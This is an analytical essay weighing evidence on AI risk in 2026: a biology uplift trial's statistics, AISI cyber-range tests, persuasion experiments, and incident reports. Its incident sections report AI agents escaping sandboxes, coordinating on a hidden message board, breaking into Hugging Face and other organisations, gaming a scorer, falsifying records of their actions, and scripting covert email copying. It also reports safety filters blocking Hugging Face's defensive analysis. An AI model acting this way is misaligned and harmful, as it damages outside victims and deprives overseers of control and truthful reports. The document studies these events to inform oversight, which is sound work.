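However, a trial that finds no difference is very informative only if it would probably have detected one. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size the trial's power. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would succeed, and recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. A separate panel of subject experts and superforecasters expected 12% and 27%. Both the researchers and the panel overestimated how many novices would finish, and with so few successes in either group the trial lost most of its power.

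The researchers used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would put at least as many of the successes in the language-model group as were observed. They counted a result as significant if that probability was 5% or less. Given five successes in the internet group, we calculate that the language-model group would have needed 13, or about 17%, to reach significance. But a true success rate of 17% would often have produced fewer than 13 successes by chance. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true rate would have needed to be about 21%, more than three times the rate in the internet group.

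The researchers' own calculation is slightly more favourable but leads to the same conclusion. They put the power at 36% if the models doubled the odds of success (a rate of about 12%) and at 73% if the models tripled them (about 17%). The trial would therefore have missed a near-doubling in the number of novices who finished almost two times in three. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with the models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need roughly 280 people in each group, three to four times as many as took part.

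Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that access to language models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. But it helps the sceptic in one way, because it makes a very large uplift on each task unlikely. A claim that the models of mid-2025 made novices ten times as likely to succeed at ordinary laboratory work would be hard to reconcile with these data.

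The evidence for a small uplift is fairly consistent. On growing and maintaining cells, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, though it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four tasks. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the language-model group. People with language models started more tasks and advanced further, but the trial does not show that more of them would have finished if it had run longer.

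Some of the trial's limits make the result look too alarming. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which somebody acting alone would have to obtain, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Other limits make the result look too reassuring, because participants could not study at home and had only eight weeks. Nearly all were novices, so the trial provides no direct evidence about trained biologists, who might ask better questions and recognise more of the wrong answers.

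The models in the trial are also no longer current. GPT-5, one of the newest, became available to participants with about two weeks left. In December 2025, the British government published a summary of two years of testing by its AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release from the responsible department, DSIT, lists as a headline finding that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of reach. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, since some novices may well complete a task with a model's help even if the average gain is too small for a trial of 153 people to detect. A randomised comparison deserves more weight than a headline as evidence of what novices could do with mid-2025 models, but neither source settles what they could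 do with the models of late 2026.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology, because the target is a set of computers and a researcher can run the same attack many times. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models try to take them over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

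In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 runs.

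The rise from three to six is weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of the nine successes in the twenty runs about 18% of the time by chance. Its results on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement, because it completed that range in 3 of 10 runs and no model had completed it before.

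The sceptic's complaint that the test was contrived was fair, and AISI made much the same point. The model began with access to the network, which a real attacker first has to gain. The network had no active defenders or some of the defensive tools that companies often use, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but that the test did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

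Some of the other conditions made the models look weaker than they were. AISI limited how much text a model could process in a run, and performance was still rising when models reached the limit. For a separate group of shorter tasks, AISI used a much tighter limit so that it could compare models over time. Without that limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon for them. An artificial test can therefore understate a capability as well as exaggerate it, so anyone who dismisses a result as contrived has to say whether the conditions raised or lowered it.

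AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger controls and automated protection on its machines. AISI designed it with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's public authority on computer security. The designers of the earlier ranges had planted weaknesses for the model to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with no intentional route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

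Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault did not interrupt. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Chance is a poor explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's results, since a model that succeeded only three times in four would succeed twelve times in a row about 3% of the time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

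This makes part of the objection out of date. In April a sceptic could say that models had succeeded only where the designers had planted weaknesses and installed no protection, but by December that was no longer true. Several other parts of the objection still hold, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out many of them. No human or AI was monitoring the network and responding to the attack. AISI had switched off one of the standard protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, although most organisations now use them. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though the models had no login details.

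AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, whereas the public versions refuse many such requests. How much this matters depends on how well the safeguards work. According to DSIT, by late 2025 AISI's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tried, although the time needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Such safeguards slow an attacker down, and a test without them shows what a determined attacker might eventually be able to do.

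The most important gap is probably the lack of defenders who respond to an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that also evaluates models, found that GPT-6 Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses (100% against 85%), but barely better at evading detection (52% against 51%). So the models have improved much more at the skills they need on AISI's ranges than at evading detection, which they would need to do against an alert security team.

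In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many that companies run. The simulation had no security team, but that is little reassurance to a company with old software and nobody monitoring its network. By then AI agents had already attacked real organisations, including Hugging Face in July 2026, so the evidence does not come only from simulations.

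### Debaters, fundraisers and chatbots

Persuasion experiments have an advantage over the biology trial and the cyber ranges because the targets are real people and researchers can recruit thousands of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered the designs in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

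In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant a human or AI persuader, and participants were not told which they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. To allow for changes that would have happened anyway, the researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

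| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best human debaters could win up to £1,000, and the debaters as a group chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid research time. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching had no significant effect on how persuasive they were, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

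The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and the AI made about 37 when unrestricted, compared with 12 when restricted. Accuracy seemed to matter little. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the two were about equally persuasive. This is a reason for concern, but the results also suggest that the AI won by making more claims, rather than through any special talent for manipulation.

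For the fourth experiment, the researchers hired canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the comparison group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Alongside its prediction about forecasting elections, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay on AI as normal technology predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. Hackenburg and colleagues clearly show AI outperforming trained people at persuasion, which seems to threaten this prediction, but they did not measure whether AI is better at persuading people to act against their own interest. A participant who changes their mind about a government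 policy in an online survey gives up nothing. Somebody who donates 20 pence is slightly poorer, but they have helped a charity they may well care about, with money they had only just received. Neither is much like handing over savings to a fraudster, or like an employee switching off a safeguard because an AI system talked them into it.

The prediction is therefore still open, but the study undermines one assumption that makes it attractive, that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anybody can be. If AI can beat professional fundraisers when the listener has only a few pence at stake, somebody who expects it to lose that advantage at higher stakes needs a reason. A good one may be that people think harder when more is at stake, and may then notice that some of the claims AI supplies so quickly are false. Hackenburg and colleagues list higher-stakes decisions, such as votes and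 large donations, as a subject for further research.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same policies again. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This supports the sceptic on lasting changes of opinion, but it is less reassuring about a vote next week or a payment this afternoon, because the effect needs to last only until the person acts.

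The set-up limits the conclusion in other ways. Participants were paid, and outside a study few people will give a stranger's political argument 14 minutes of attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people may matter more than how persuasive each message is. The persuaders could not paste in prepared text, which a real campaign would allow. They were also strangers, and a friend or a doctor might do better. The study did not test the defence that LeCun expects, a personal AI assistant that screens out manipulative messages. Since participants were poor at spotting false claims on their own, it would be useful to know how much such an assistant helps.

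### From capability to harm

All these experiments measure capability under stated conditions. To get from there to the amount of harm, we also need to know how often people will try. In a simple model, the expected number of harmful successes in a year is

S = N × p

where N is the number of attempts and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds against whatever defences exist. The biology trial estimates how much access to a language model changes p, for novices in a particular laboratory. It cannot estimate N, because the researchers recruited and paid the people who made the attempts.

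Suppose, for illustration, that ten people a year attempt something terrible and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. If AI multiplies each attempt's chance of success by 1.4, this rises to 0.14. But if AI also makes the project look feasible to people who would never have started, and the number of attempts triples, it rises to 0.42. In this example, most of the increase comes from the number of attempts, which no laboratory trial measures. Defences can lower the chance of success without any change to the model, for example when a supplier refuses a suspicious order or a security team notices an intruder.

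In cybersecurity, tests do give a clue about N because they show what an attempt costs. People can afford to repeat an attack that costs $168 and needs no skilled labour. But we can't tell from the price how many people want to try, or how many already could without AI. Records of real incidents help with that, though they have their own problems.

Experiments can inform policy even though they do not measure risk, which some sceptics take as a reason to call them useless. If a model cannot do something even when researchers remove its safeguards and give it plenty of time, it probably has a low chance of doing it for an ordinary criminal. If it can, the debate can move on to the more useful questions of whether people will attempt it and whether defences will stop them. Companies already use such results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. However, a model's failure is good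 evidence only if researchers tried hard to make it succeed, and small trials and tight limits on computing both make failure more likely.

The difference between how AI systems perform in tests and in use is often called the evaluation gap. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views, takes two causes from the International AI Safety Report 2026: models can produce inflated test results, and test conditions can differ materially from the real world. In the biology trial, an example of the second cause, models that beat experts on written questions gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. Test conditions can also hide a capability, as AISI's limits on computing did.

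The post recommends testing throughout a system's life, with different tests for the companies that develop models and the organisations that use them. It also calls for qualified examiners and for common standards that allow for local languages and uses. It predicts that better evaluation will increase trust, lower costs and speed up adoption, but gives no figures. The case for repeated testing is stronger. AISI's results changed within a month because Anthropic supplied a newer version of the same model, so a single test before release could have missed the improvement. A hospital that buys a prediction tool also needs to know how the tool performs on its own patients, as doctors who used Epic's sepsis tool learned.

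According to the post, eleven jurisdictions, including the EU, India and Singapore, have followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. The American agreements to test models before release are voluntary, so a company can decline. Even with full access, examiners struggle to keep up. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by then. AISI spent five months building a range that it expected to last beyond 2026, but two models solved it before the end of that year.

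## Incident reports from 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models, which it had been testing for hacking skills. Unlike the biology trial and the simulated networks, which could show only what AI systems might do, this attack had a real victim. Sceptics and worried observers agree on nearly all the facts of the attack but draw opposite conclusions from them.

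### The attack and the August reports

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. Many of the agents it trained in May and June were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how both barriers failed. On 12 May an agent left a note for others in a software service they all used, and two weeks later an agent got onto the internet. The agents came to use the service as a message board, and on 4 July their heavy activity crashed it. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted their cybersecurity tests. The managers in charge had not realised the board existed, and by 8 July agents had made another.

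In ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden string as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents found a way to work out the hidden strings without breaking into anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why they still attacked Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and they attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved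 their scores.

About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and made the link to Hugging Face the next day. The damage was modest for an intrusion of this size. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

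### The marketing explanation

Some people think OpenAI invented or inflated the story to impress investors. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, quotes one social media user who called the story "a marketing pitch for their models".

The record makes it unlikely that OpenAI and Hugging Face invented the attack. Hugging Face announced it first, and reported it to law enforcement before knowing who was behind it. When OpenAI came forward, the two companies differed on how the agents got in. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset, and OpenAI's August account includes both. People who had planned a stunt together would probably have agreed on a story first. The publicity also brought OpenAI legal trouble, with a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general in August and a lawsuit from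 California in November.

The software developer Simon Willison wondered how OpenAI could have failed to notice. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Willison (2026) passes on Martin Alderson's suggestion that the company was probably running a huge number of tests at once. METR's investigators later reported that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so Alderson seems to have been right.

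A milder version of the charge, that OpenAI had a motive to exaggerate, is more plausible. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" and a "warning shot", which also advertises how capable its models are, and investors don't always punish bad news about safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced a delay in November. A company with such a motive needs an outside check. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It obtained about 1,300 transcripts, so many that it had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of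 their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

Their report is good evidence that the agents did what OpenAI said they did. We can't learn from it how well OpenAI had guarded the agents or whether its repairs will work, because the agreed scope left out both questions.

### Bad security with the safeguards off

The Breakthrough Journal essay that mocked RAND's extinction scenarios gives a more serious explanation of the attack. Its two writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured sandbox, and turned off safeguards used in its commercial products. The writers compare such tests to test flights, which push a prototype aircraft until something fails. They add that every high-profile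 incident involved models in such tests, and that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in a commercial model with reasonable safeguards.

OpenAI's own account confirms most of this. The agents cheated increasingly during a training run that helped produce the main model, and the training process rewarded them for it. OpenAI also had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the standard ChatGPT set-up made the model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

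OpenAI ran both of these checks itself, with hindsight. Even a hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to 700 agents, would leave seven, and a single agent started the message board.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, treats the attack as a failure of the kind that complex technology inevitably produces. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents" in 1984 and argued that even flawless management could not prevent them. The essay cites the Morris worm of 1988 as a precedent. A graduate student released a self-copying program to measure the size of the internet, and a bug caused it to disable some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. The United States responded by creating an emergency response team, initially with four part-time workers, and similar teams elsewhere took until about 2005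 to form a working network. The essay recommends that governments build similar response capacity for AI agents now, and warns against banning whole categories of experiment.

The advice about response teams is sensible, but Perrow's term "normal accident" understates OpenAI's responsibility. A normal accident happens despite good management, and OpenAI's management missed repeated warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents moving through the network, and Axios reports that those on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI now writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

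Poor containment is a good reply to somebody who thinks the agents wanted to be free. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, took a similar view, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But poor containment also supports outside oversight of AI companies, including checks on their sandboxes. If the software has no will of its own, the people who trained it, set it impossible tasks and left the monitoring off are responsible for what it did.

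### Whether developers can control their systems

Others see the attack as a sign that companies cannot reliably control what they build. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. In September a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

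By that definition, OpenAI lost part of its control for nearly two months. It failed to keep its agents off the internet or away from each other, even after it rebuilt the service in July. But it could still stop them, and it began shutting down the test runs on 19 July when it discovered the intrusion.

The agents' reasoning also makes it hard to describe them as tools that just followed instructions. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and noted the risk, but reasoned that it served the goal. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join. However, the record contains little sign that the agents were plotting against people. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the METR and Redwood findings, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did try to falsify records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records, but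 the falsifications investigators found were small and easy to notice. The incident is an elaborate case of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

Platformer argues that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, and that a victim has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient. Both points are right. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have controlled these agents or merely failed to. Its retrospective checks suggest that ordinary precautions would have caught the attack early, which favours the sceptics. Two later events count against them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. On 18 November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to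 copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, without being sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, in which case a safety measure produced a new fault. The company evidently cannot yet predict everything its training will do, but none of this shows that close monitoring would fail.

The July attack also bears on the argument by Narayanan and Kapoor that organisations would withdraw a misbehaving system long before putting it in charge of anything important. OpenAI did quarantine the main model, which it had never meant to release. But the model had been visibly misbehaving for weeks by then, and it attacked another company although no one had put it in charge of anything.

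### Other companies and the attack on a British ministry

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic found that models had entered the real systems of three organisations across six of those runs (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). It had told the models that the exercises were simulated and offline, but the test environments, which other companies supplied, were misconfigured.

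Poor containment explains nearly everything about these incidents except why the models behaved differently once they were outside the sandbox. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. The effect on outsiders therefore depends on the model as well as the sandbox.

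Meta disclosed a similar escape. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in disclosures by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that Australia opened a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote other files to an internal government server. In October, agents probed Epoch AI's live website after researchers set them an impossible task and told them never to give up. The researchers said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

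All these companies and researchers were running tests or experiments, but the attack that hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions on 26 November was evidently deliberate. AI's part in it is much less certain. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, first told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street said that day only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested it. The government has not named a suspect, identified the agency that made the assessment or explained what the AI did, including whether people used it for help or let agents carry out the attack.

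Speed alone is weak evidence that an attack used AI, since the Morris worm spread to thousands of machines within hours in 1988. Officials may have better evidence that they cannot publish, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly warns against treating their assessment as a completed forensic finding.

The wider pattern has somewhat better support. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that attackers still exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but that their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This suggests that AI is increasing the number of attempts more than it is creating new kinds of attack. The finding also fits Breakthrough Journal's view that the main danger comes from people who misuse AI. It shows that a sceptic about machine intent can take that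 danger seriously.

### Disclosure and unreleased models

Helen Toner directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Toner (2026), in *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, points out that the public learned of the July attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. She says no policy then in force on the risks of frontier models would have required them to tell the public, or even a government agency. She does not go through the statutes one by one or rule out that a general data breach law might have applied.

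Toner's explanation is that governments had focused on the release of models. In 2026 the White House began, in practice, to require safety tests before a company could release a leading model widely. But OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the attack, so a test required only before release would not have covered it. Companies use their most advanced models internally, including to build the next ones, and Toner thinks outsiders should be able to see how. She notes that regulators already oversee the internal work of banks, chemical plants and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

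Toner's first proposal is to run the existing safety tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models inside each company. That would cover unreleased models, but the July attack exposes two weaknesses. Only two months passed between the first note on the message board and the attack, so a quarterly test could have missed the whole episode. The agents also attacked during a test, so extra tests of this kind would add to the danger unless companies first improve their containment. Her longer-term suggestions address the July failures better. She would consider compulsory incident reports and examiners who work inside the companies, as they do at major banks. An examiner on site could have asked why staff let the test continue after the June alert.

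A sceptic can answer that existing law punishes careless companies. According to Inc. Russia, California is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and has asked the court to order changes to the company's tests. The state alleges at least 80 incidents, most of them previously unknown to the public, but no court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that the company also complains that the state singled it out for a risk the whole industry faces.

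Lawsuits depend on somebody knowing about the breach, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. A company that discloses an incident also gives prosecutors evidence, while one that keeps quiet may escape liability. Without a duty to disclose, companies can therefore be penalised for being honest, which strengthens the case for at least requiring disclosure.

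Voluntary reports also often lack detail. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells AI security, had found 59 public incidents of agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The median delay between an agent's first action and disclosure was 70 days, though the length of a delay depends on which event counts as the first action. OpenAI disclosed its role ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began, but 70 days after the first note on the message board.

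The July attack also gives opponents of hasty rules an argument, because a measure meant to stop attackers hindered a victim. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading American models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, and the team had to use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Platformer attributes the filters to limits that the Trump administration had imposed as a condition of release. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access without the filters, which suggests that a rule of this kind needs an exception for defenders from the start.

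### What a collection of incidents can prove

Case reports rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's review is an exception. It found that a model entered a real system in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Cross reports a study by AISI in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, which is nearly two thousand times Anthropic's rate. The definitions and conditions differed, so neither figure gives the rate for ordinary use. Even a low rate can produce many incidents at these companies' scale. At Anthropic's rate, a model would enter a real system in about 43 of a million similar runs.

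Some of the surge in reports after July must come from the search for incidents, so the surge doesn't show that agents began to misbehave more often. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company found it only when it went looking. By late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report that Parekh quotes. The reports are also mostly about hacking, partly because the companies were testing for hacking skills, so we can learn much less from them about biology or financial markets.

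Inferring the risk of catastrophe from these incidents is harder still. Astronomers know how much rarer asteroid strikes become as they get larger, but nobody knows the equivalent for AI incidents. Stolen credentials and a fortnight of repairs might be the lower end of a range that extends to disaster, or careful monitoring might keep nearly all such failures small. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR and Redwood investigators calls July "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. The description is fair, but the claim that it might be the last is a forecast about later systems, which the July record cannot establish.

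The incidents do refute the view that AI agents attacking outsiders without orders is science fiction. How much they should change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on what that person would have expected anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that developers will eventually lose control of an AI system with catastrophic results, and that the July attack was three times as likely if this will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should rise to about 14%. A sceptic who thought careless companies were equally likely to have such accidents in either case would stay at about 5%.

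Better investigations could narrow that disagreement. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace incidents to their causes in training, judge whether the developer's fixes address those causes, and find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days its own team spent at OpenAI.

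## Data on adoption and harm so far

The incidents of 2026 mostly began in AI companies' own tests. How soon AI changes the rest of society depends on how quickly other people and organisations adopt it. In their best-known argument, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may keep improving and expect its effects to be on the scale of electricity's, but they think those effects will take decades to arrive. They conclude that institutions will have time to adapt and governments will not need drastic measures.

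### The argument from slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates several steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the technology's wider spread through firms and public bodies, which may have to change their structure as well as their tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and gives each stage its own measure.

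| Stage | Example | Suitable measure | Causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product | AI code editor | Uplift studies | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

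Benchmarks cover only the first stage. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions. The second stage is slow wherever errors could cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars drive in more places and collect more data, but they needed over two decades because safety concerns limited how far they could expand each round.

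Users can also be slow to adopt new techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor list about 50 applications used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

The last stage of adoption, reorganising work around the new technology, takes longest. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity barely affected American productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line. They also had to hire, train and manage people differently, and they learned how by experiment.

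Faster invention would not remove these later delays. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that for that reason they found it strange that their essay had won new readers after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They had never predicted that capabilities would stall, and they said a breakthrough should not count against them either. If so, their argument can be tested only with data on use, output and harm, not with the benchmark results that dominate public debate.

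### Use, output and jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a survey from August 2024, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That estimate implies that AI makes an assisted hour about 25% more productive, which a survey of hours cannot test. The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults in three years, although chatbots are free to try and computers were expensive.

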